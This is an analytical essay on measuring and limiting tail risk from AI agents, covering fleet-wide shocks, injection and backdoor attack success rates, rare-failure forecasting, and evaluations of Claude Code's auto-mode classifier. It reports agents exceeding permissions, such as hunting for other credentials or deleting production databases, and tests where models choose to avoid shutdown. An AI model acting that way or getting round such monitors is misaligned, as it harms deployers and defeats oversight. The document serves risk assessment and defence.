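The deployer can use this to compare safeguards. Halving the number of records the agent can reach would save $140 per session, and so would halving the number of steps.

Multiplying the three factors underestimates the expected loss when they rise together. An attacker who takes control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, and may also delete the logs that staff need for repairs and use permissions that the agent normally doesn't. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions, 3% of them under attack. Multiplying the factors' averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack. A deployer can avoid this error by calculating the loss separately for normal sessions and sessions under attack.

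### When monitoring and rollback are not enough

Nagaraj and Lee judge whether a deployment is acceptable by setting a limit on its expected shortfall, rather than by its expected harm. In their example, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. The deployer has three kinds of control: review, rollback, and prevention, which makes an action impossible for the agent. The key assumption is that neither review nor rollback affects an irreversible action.

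Suppose such an action happens in a share p of sessions and costs at least θ. If p is below 1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least:

θ × p/0.01

In the paper's example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.6%, which gives roughly $29,700. The deployer's limit is $2,500, so the agent would be far over it even if staff caught and repaired every other mistake. The simulated figure is higher, about $148,000, because many of the irreversible losses are well above $50,000. The cheapest acceptable solution in the model prevents about 99% of this class of harm.

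Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption about review is reasonable when someone reads the logs after a payment has gone out, but not when someone has to approve the payment first. If approval blocks a share q of the bad payments, the minimum falls to 1 − q of its previous value. To bring the minimum from $148,000 to below $2,500, reviewers would have to miss no more than about 1.7% of the bad payments. The reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 40 out of 50 planted errors, would leave it at about $30,000. So approval can replace prevention in principle, but only with very reliable reviewers.

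The assumption also doesn't hold in Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation, where reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, including irreversible ones. Expected shortfall still never fell below the limit, partly because reviewers have limited capacity and check a smaller share when many actions need attention at once. Value at risk did fall below the limit, because it doesn't reflect how large the worst losses are.

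Prevention and approval may be more alike in practice than the theorem suggests. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if large transfers go through a separate system with its own authorisation. An agent could then prepare the payment, and a person could send it with credentials that the agent never has. This is a stronger control than an approval step for an agent that already holds the credentials, because the agent can't send the payment itself.

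Whether an agent meets the $2,500 limit depends on both the size and the frequency of its losses. A $50,000 loss would be acceptable if it happened in fewer than 1 in 2,000 sessions and the agent caused no other losses. If an agent's only possible loss has a chance of 1% or less, its expected shortfall is 100 times its expected loss. Actions A and B from the opening example therefore both have an expected shortfall of $100 per run, even though one can lose $100 and the other $10 million. A per-run limit would treat them the same, so the limit on expected shortfall, like one on the chance of ruin, should cover everything the agents do in a year.

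Nagaraj and Lee also claim that agents have no equivalent of bank capital, because money held in reserve can't undo irreversible harm. This is convincing for leaked medical records, but less so for the disaster in their own example, an irrevocable transfer of typically $80,000, which a reserve of that size would cover.

### One shock for the whole fleet

A common shock is a single fault that makes many agents fail together, such as a bad model update or a malicious instruction that works on every copy of a model. Nagaraj and Lee add such a shock to each agent's ordinary losses and ask what happens as the fleet grows.

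In dollars, their numerical example could look like this. Each agent has ordinary losses of $15,000 a year and a 3% chance of losing another $100,000 in a shock. The expected loss is $18,000 per agent, whether the shocks strike agents separately or all at once. The average loss in the worst 5% of years is very different (treating the ordinary losses as constant):

| Agents in the fleet | Separate shocks, loss per agent | One shared shock, loss per agent |
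|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 100 | $21,900 | $75,000 |
| 10,000 | $18,400 | $75,000 |

With a shared shock, the figure is $100,000 × 0.03/0.05 + $15,000, which doesn't depend on the number of agents because a single event hits all of them, however large the fleet. It is harder to know how often failures are shared, and by how many agents.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulations suggest that pooling agents still has some benefit when they share a model. They estimated how much protection each agent needs against its worst 1% of outcomes. A single agent needed $2,245, compared with $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents and $782 per agent in a fleet of 256 that share a model. Sharing a model made the requirement five times as large, but it was still 65% lower than for a single agent. Their advice to give such fleets no credit for diversification therefore seems too strict,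 at least with these numbers.

Using several models lowers the worst-case average, but by less than in proportion to the number of models. Splitting the fleet in the table equally between two models with independent shocks would lower it only from $75,000 to about $66,000, because the chance that some part of the fleet fails nearly doubles. With three models it would be about $50,000, and with ten about $32,500. The shocks may not be independent, since the same malicious text can work on several models.

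In Nagaraj and Lee's basic model, a deployer has two effective ways to control irreversible actions. It can remove the permission or reduce the share of the fleet that a shock can reach. Suppose the action costs $1 million and 1% of agents take it in a normal year, but each year has a 3% chance of a shock that makes half of the exposed agents take it. If the whole fleet is exposed, the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of years is $304,000. If the deployer tries each model update on 5% of its agents first, this drops to $24,700, provided that the fault shows up before the other agents get the update.

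All these parameters are illustrative, and the chance of a common shock is the hardest to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee note that a deployer may have seen at most one such shock in its history. But even without knowing that probability, it can find out which agents share a model, a prompt, a tool or a credential. It can then add up what those agents could destroy if they all failed in the same hour, and use that total as the blast radius when it assigns tiers. For example, 1,000 agents that each have a $10,000 payment limit could lose $10 million to one bad update.

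### Failures that spread between agents

A fault can also start in one agent and spread. Nagaraj and Lee model this like an epidemic, using the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If this number is 0.8, an outbreak in a large fleet reaches five agents on average and then dies out. If it is 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet.

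Splitting the fleet into 16 groups with no shared credentials or tools would limit the second kind of outbreak to about 5% of the fleet. That limit holds for an accident that starts in one group, but an attacker who can start in all 16 could still reach 80%.

Technical separation isn't enough if agents can message each other. A compromised agent may persuade another, which then acts with its own legitimate permissions. If each faulty agent spreads the fault to 0.8 others on average through shared tools and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent can also spread the technical fault. If it can't, neither route is strong enough to sustain a large outbreak in this example.

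Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with entirely different models can have bad years at the same time if they defer to one another more under stress. Whether real agents do this is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't test agents under stress.

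### Limiting the worst outcomes of a workflow

Many metrics for agents are averages that hide rare disasters. The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool well, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misusing one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that misuses a tool once in 100 opportunities and uses tools well the other 99 times scores 0.98, whether the mistake was a pointless search or a wrong wire transfer. Multiplying the rate of violations by their average severity would account for the size of the mistake, but the result is an expected value, so actions A and B would still get the same score.

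Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, limit the worst outcomes instead. Their software gives each workflow a risk budget of 20 points and checks every step:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software generates 200 possible outputs for it.
2. Fixed rules and a second language model give each output a risk score.
3. The software averages roughly the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on the highest.
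4. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the action runs and its cost comes off the budget. If not, the software blocks it and asks for another action. After repeated failures, for example three, it ends the workflow with a safe reply.

Under the fixed rules, a high-risk irreversible action uses at least 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 points of the budget before the second model adjusts the score. The budget would allow one such action but not two. Like the running totals that Bahidika proposed, it can therefore stop harm that builds up over several steps.

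Pan and colleagues tested the method against three kinds of attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over four language models:

| Attack | No defence | Best competing defence | Tail limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 77% | 64% | 45% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| Hidden backdoor | 85% | 64% | 35% |

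When there was no attack, agents completed 64% of their tasks with the tail limit and 62% without any defence. However, 30% to 45% of attacks still succeeded against the tail limit, which is far too many to let an agent make large payments alone. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the method reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 48% to 4%, but it also flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky, so sending every flagged action to a person would create a lot of unnecessary work. The method needs 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence, mostly because of the sampling.

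The most relevant test for risk tiers replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average. Attacks through the user's request then succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence. This was partly because the limit became looser. An ordinary average is always lower than the average of the worst 5%, so more actions fit within the same budget. A fairer comparison would have lowered the budget for the ordinary average. But the looser limit doesn't explain why this version also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack (59% instead of 64%).

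Removing the weights in step 3 raised the success rate of attacks through the user's request from 45% to 62.5%. This result is harder to explain, because the weights differ by only about 5%, which makes the measure almost the same as ordinary expected shortfall.

The method is also less sensitive to very rare failures than its name suggests. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in 200 samples. The samples also show only what the agent might produce, not the consequences. If neither the rules nor the second model can detect that a volume holds a live database, generating 200 versions of the command to delete it won't help.

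### What insurers cover

A deployer that can't remove a risk may want to insure it, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance market that isn't ready for this. Most of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that insurers didn't price with agents in mind. Whether such a policy would pay for a deleted database or a wrong payment depends on its general wording.

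Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI. Policies that explicitly cover it are also appearing, but their terms are inconsistent. Trout and colleagues think that coverage worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and tests. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and some of the colleagues work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in this market. They recommend that insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure at an AI model provider, at least for now.

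They report that published benchmarks show AI models becoming more accurate and better aligned, but that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. The worst incidents also seem to be getting worse. Their examples range from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026.

A few prominent cases are weak evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous, especially since wider use would produce larger record losses even if agents stayed the same. The distinction matters less to an insurer, which has to pay the larger claims in either case.

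Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. They therefore recommend that insurers set prices partly by testing the agents and inspecting their safeguards. Underwriters may be too optimistic. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

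### Why large or shared losses need more capital

An insurer needs enough money to pay claims in bad years as well as average ones. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, expects claims of $1 million a year and wants to be able to pay them in 199 years out of 200. Premiums cover the expected claims, and investors supply the rest of the money in return for 10% a year:

| Risk per policy | Money the insurer needs | Premium per policy |
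|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $100,000, independent of the others | $1.9 million | $1,090 |
| 0.01% chance of losing $10 million, independent of the others | $10 million | $1,900 |
| 1% chance of losing $100,000, with all customers affected together | $100 million | $10,900 |

The expected loss is $1,000 per policy in every row. Failures in the second row are 100 times rarer and 100 times larger than in the first, and the insurer needs about five times as much money. The premium should rise by about 74%, even though a record of fewer incidents would look like good news.

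The shared loss is much more expensive to insure, even though no single customer loses more than in the first row. Shared losses are a realistic concern because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Insurers can reduce the amount they need by limiting what they pay. A limit of $1 million per policy would cut the amount needed in the second row from $10 million to $1 million, but a customer whose agent caused a $10 million loss would bear the other $9 million. The same limit would change nothing in the third row, because each loss is only $100,000, so the insurer needs a limit on its total payments for one event, or an exclusion.

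A deployer may therefore be insured against an isolated mistake by its own agent but not against a faulty update that hits thousands of companies on the same day. It should check how its policy defines a single event and whether the policy excludes failures at the model provider. If the policy excludes them, the deployer has to keep its worst loss from a common shock within what it can afford, for example by limiting the total amount of money its agents can move in a day.

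## Forecasting rare failures from test results

Deployers and insurers often need to know how likely a failure is when no test has produced it. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it treats all runs without a failure equally, although some may have come much closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each test input came to causing a failure, and uses the closest ones to forecast failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test.

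### From near-failures to a forecast

A language model can respond differently to the same input because it picks each word at random according to probabilities. Every input therefore has some probability p of producing a particular bad output, such as a command that deletes a live database, even if the model almost always responds safely. If the bad output is one exact piece of text, testers can calculate p from the model's word probabilities without running the model until the text appears. If many different outputs would count as bad, testers have to estimate p by running the input many times and counting the bad outputs.

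Jones and colleagues turn p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is about −3 when p is 2 in a billion and 0 when p is 37%, and it rises without limit as p approaches 100%. This scale separates tiny probabilities that would all look like zero on an ordinary graph. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Score every test input and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate how rare each of these scores is. In a test of 1,000 inputs, about 1 input in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 2 in 1,000 reach the next one, and so on.
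3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a deployment of n inputs by setting S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

(Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 4 with the opposite sign for b, which appears to be a slip.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, as do the curves for large bank losses. For many common distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow this pattern.

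Suppose 1 input in 1,000 scores at least −3 and 1 in 10,000 scores at least −2.5. Then a is about −4.6, b is about −20.7, and every tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score:

| Share of inputs | Score ψ | Probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | −1 | 6.6% |

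The last row is a forecast for the riskiest of 10 million inputs. A deployer probably cares more about the chance that at least one of them produces a bad output, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If the line holds and the model responds to each input once, the inputs produce 0.62 bad outputs on average, and the chance of at least one is 46%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

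Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the probability of failure on the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

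The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. So the method is usually close but sometimes fails badly, and a deployer with only one forecast can't tell whether that forecast is badly wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

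Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. This takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The experiment closest to an agent's decisions used multiple-choice questions that offered the model a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown, and an acceptable one. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model, and forecast how likely the misaligned choice would be under the worst prompt. When no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points. This is useful evidence about how system prompts affect choices, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model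 may act differently with real tools than it does when picking an answer.

The test and deployment inputs also came from the same source. A deployer that tests an agent on last year's tasks and then gives it new ones doesn't meet this condition.

### Where the errors come from

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tests the method on real user prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measures the probability that a model's response will begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next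 and 246 for the largest.

They split the error for the highest score in deployment into three main parts:

forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

The noise comes from which inputs the test happens to sample. The highest score in a test of 1,000 inputs might be one that 1 in 300 inputs would reach, or 1 in 5,000. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. When the forecast uses ten scores and the usual method of estimating their rarity, the noise makes it slightly too high on average.

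Extending the line magnifies such errors. The next table changes one score in the earlier example by 0.1 and keeps the score at 1 in 1,000 fixed:

| Score at 1 in 10,000 | Probability at 1 in 10 million | Chance of any bad output in 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2.6 | 1.7% | 13% |
| −2.5 | 6.6% | 46% |
| −2.4 | 16% | 85% |

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a small test can mislead. In a test of 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, raising ξ (1/α) from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference almost disappeared. The heavy tails came from the scale. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, so they pile up near that limit, and the tails were light when Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit.

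A straight-line forecast is too low if the true scores rise faster than the line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried five other scores on WildChat, including response length and toxicity, with 5,000 test prompts. The average forecast was too high for four of them, so adding a fixed safety margin to every forecast wouldn't work well.

Missing kinds of input are probably the most serious problem for deployers, because they always bias the forecast downwards. If one task in 2,000 involves a stray production credential, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 tasks would include about 50. If the test includes none, the line describes only tasks without a credential. If an agent's behaviour on those tasks carries no information about what it does when it finds a credential, a better formula can't fix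 the forecast, and the deployer has to add tasks with credentials to the test.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model. During training, their software repeatedly splits a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It uses the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

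A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a bad output rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets an input's score influence training only when this would lower the score. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

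They tested it in two settings, and in both they made sure that the test set would usually lack a rare, risky kind of input:

| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A small language model must not reveal a password | A simulated agent must reach a goal and avoid traps |
| Test set | 44 prompts | 96 layouts |
| Deployment set | 891 prompts | 1,920 layouts |
| Rare kind of input | Attacks optimised against the model (0.32%) | Layouts with many traps (about 0.15%) |
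| Cut in squared error | About 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Cut from ordinary training to reduce risk or improve performance | Less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

Cutting squared error 60-fold cuts the error itself roughly eightfold. The password game measures error in the logarithm of the probability, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 100 would instead be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. In the gridworld, ordinary training did as well as Schwarzer and Niekum's method at first. When they also corrected each forecast using its past errors, their method cut squared error 52-fold and ordinary training cut it 26-fold.

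In the password game, much of the improvement seems to come from making leaks less likely overall. Training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. It can also narrow the spread of the highest scores, which makes almost any forecast more accurate. After Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this narrowing in a harder version of the game, the trained model's forecasts were worse than the original model's. A deployer that mainly wants fewer leaks may not mind, but the 60-fold figure is weak evidence that the scores now follow a straighter line.

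They also developed a version that limits how far the scores can move. It cut the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this gain remained after the same adjustment. In the WildChat test, the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, whereas the models from their first attempts had answered such prompts mostly with asterisks.

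Training on a score can also hide a problem that the score doesn't measure. The password score covers only the first word of a response, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the response. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer responses from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

Most deployers can't use this remedy because they rent a model and can't retrain it. A model developer could use it, and would have more reason to if many customers needed forecasts from their own small tests.

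### Applying the forecasts to agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps before it does harm, so testers usually have to estimate p by running the whole task many times. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeated business tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Several other tasks had no damage in eight runs, which is still consistent with a damage rate of up to 37%. Such tasks also have no usable score, because an estimated p of zero makes ψ minus infinity.

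Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Testers make a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. For example, if the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain bad output, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method, and used the results to forecast the worst case on new requests. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly increase the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Testing only one version of each task could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

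In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that deletes a production database to explain why estimating the probability of rare events matters. Their experiments use two small language models and rare events in text, some with a probability of one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, they could check the true probabilities only because the events were simple.

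*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies a task closer to an agent's work. In its main example, a model completes code for checking a secret token and occasionally writes a comparison whose running time could leak information about the secret. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs about 1,000 labelled runs for failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, plus the full word probabilities of the model before and after safety training. Like Yang and colleagues' method, it estimates the failure rate on given prompts, so the deployer must still find out which tasks its agent will face.

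*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach, which takes real conversations with an older model, replaces its latest response with one from a new model, and counts the misbehaviour. The researchers extended this to about 120,000 sessions of a coding agent used by OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools so that the agent couldn't damage real systems. A separate model could hardly distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

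The method predicts average rates and has had some large errors. In ordinary chats, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as predicted. The method also can't measure very rare failures directly, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Testers could take inputs from realistic sessions, use importance sampling to estimate p for each one and then extend the line, but none of these papers does all three for an agent's tool calls.

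### From probability to damage

Even a perfect forecast of p doesn't give the size of the loss. In the first example, 10 million tasks produce 0.62 bad outputs on average. The average total loss is $31 if each bad output misfiles a ticket and costs $50, but $6.2 million if each one deletes a database and costs $10 million. A straight line through the scores also can't be used to estimate α, the tail index of the losses in dollars.

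The probability of a failure and the damage it does may rise together, as they did in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service sessions. The deployer should therefore define the bad output narrowly, for example as "deletes a production volume", and separately estimate how much damage it would do.

A high forecast is a good reason to put an action in a stricter tier, and the inputs with the highest scores show where to look for the cause. A low forecast is much weaker evidence that an action is safe, because the test may lack the kind of input that causes the failure. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) similarly argues that no number of clean runs should allow an agent to take destructive or irreversible actions without approval. This rule makes sense where one failure could be ruinous, but it is probably too strict for an irreversible action when an enforced limit keeps the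 possible loss small.

With such a limit, even a rough forecast can be enough. If software limits the loss from each failure to $1,000, the three lines in the sensitivity table give an average total loss of about $145 to $1,900 for 10 million tasks, and a deployer could reasonably accept any amount in that range. If each failure costs $10 million, the range is about $1.4 million to $19 million, and the deployer would need a much better forecast or a way to limit the damage.

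## Claude Code's auto mode: changing permissions after measurement

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running most commands or changing files. During 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode. It published test results during the transition, so outsiders can judge how well they support the change.

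Auto mode appeared as an option on 24 March. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason for the change. Users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence of inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, although they may also reject a plan because they want a different design.

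In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all permission checks turned off. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore little or no review.

### The three tiers of March 2026

The first version sorted actions like this:

| Tier | Actions | Rule |
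|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions the user has already allowed | Run |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | Run; the user can review the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools | A second AI model, the classifier, decides |

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends user rules that would let almost any code run. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

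The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, makes a yes-or-no decision on whether to flag an action. If it flags the action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so these can't directly influence its decisions.

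When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Anthropic's examples of what the classifier should block include an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials. The PocketOS deletion began in much the same way a month later, in a different product.

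On the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are non-deterministic. He prefers a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

### What 52 dangerous actions can show

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real dangerous actions. The dangerous actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

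| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% means about 9 of the 52. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion p from n cases, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Reducing the margin to three points would take a sample of around 600 dangerous actions. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

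Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how severe the dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones. The fast filter alone would block 850 harmless calls and let through 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Both stages together would block 40 harmless calls and let through 1.7 dangerous ones. The second stage thus avoids 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. If each needless block costs $1, the second stage is worth using only when a dangerous action costs less than about $780.

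If dangerous calls were 100 times rarer, the break-even loss would be $78,000. A deployer could reasonably use both stages for ordinary commands and the strict filter alone for those that could do the most harm.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

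### The evidence for the August change

Before changing the default, Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. Its strongest evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Anthropic then compared their decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

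| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed flat. Fatigue matters, but people approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending them fewer requests might not help much.

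The table also shows that a second check by such a reviewer would add little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their check would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16, so people and the classifier seem to have trouble with the same commands.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to ambiguous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% is much less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest.

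Two outside companies ran further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier and held out a separate set. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These miss rates, the 11% in the tester study and the 17% in March come from different sets of actions, so they don't form a trend.

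Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious instructions in web pages and other material could make the agent do serious harm. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but if all ten repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is about 4%. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without it.

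### Sessions in which users chose their mode

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded any harm in them from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

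This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic told people to keep manually reviewing actions on high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would have involved production systems more often and contained more severe harm, even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, so this is less likely to explain the whole gap, but manual users may also have done riskier work in general.

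Looking only at flagged sessions can mislead too. Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Severe harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, the number of sessions graded or any comparison of the model's grades with human ones.

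Even accurate counts wouldn't measure the size of the largest losses. If each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, 63 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions would contain severe harm. At $10,000 each, the losses would be $630,000 and $240,000. One additional $1 million loss in auto mode would reverse that result but raise the count only from 24 to 25.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has the same problem on a larger scale. It is a public collection of 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, and a model labelled 3.4% of them severe. If a severe incident cost $1 million, a significant one $5,000 and the rest $100 each, the severe incidents would account for about 97% of the total loss.

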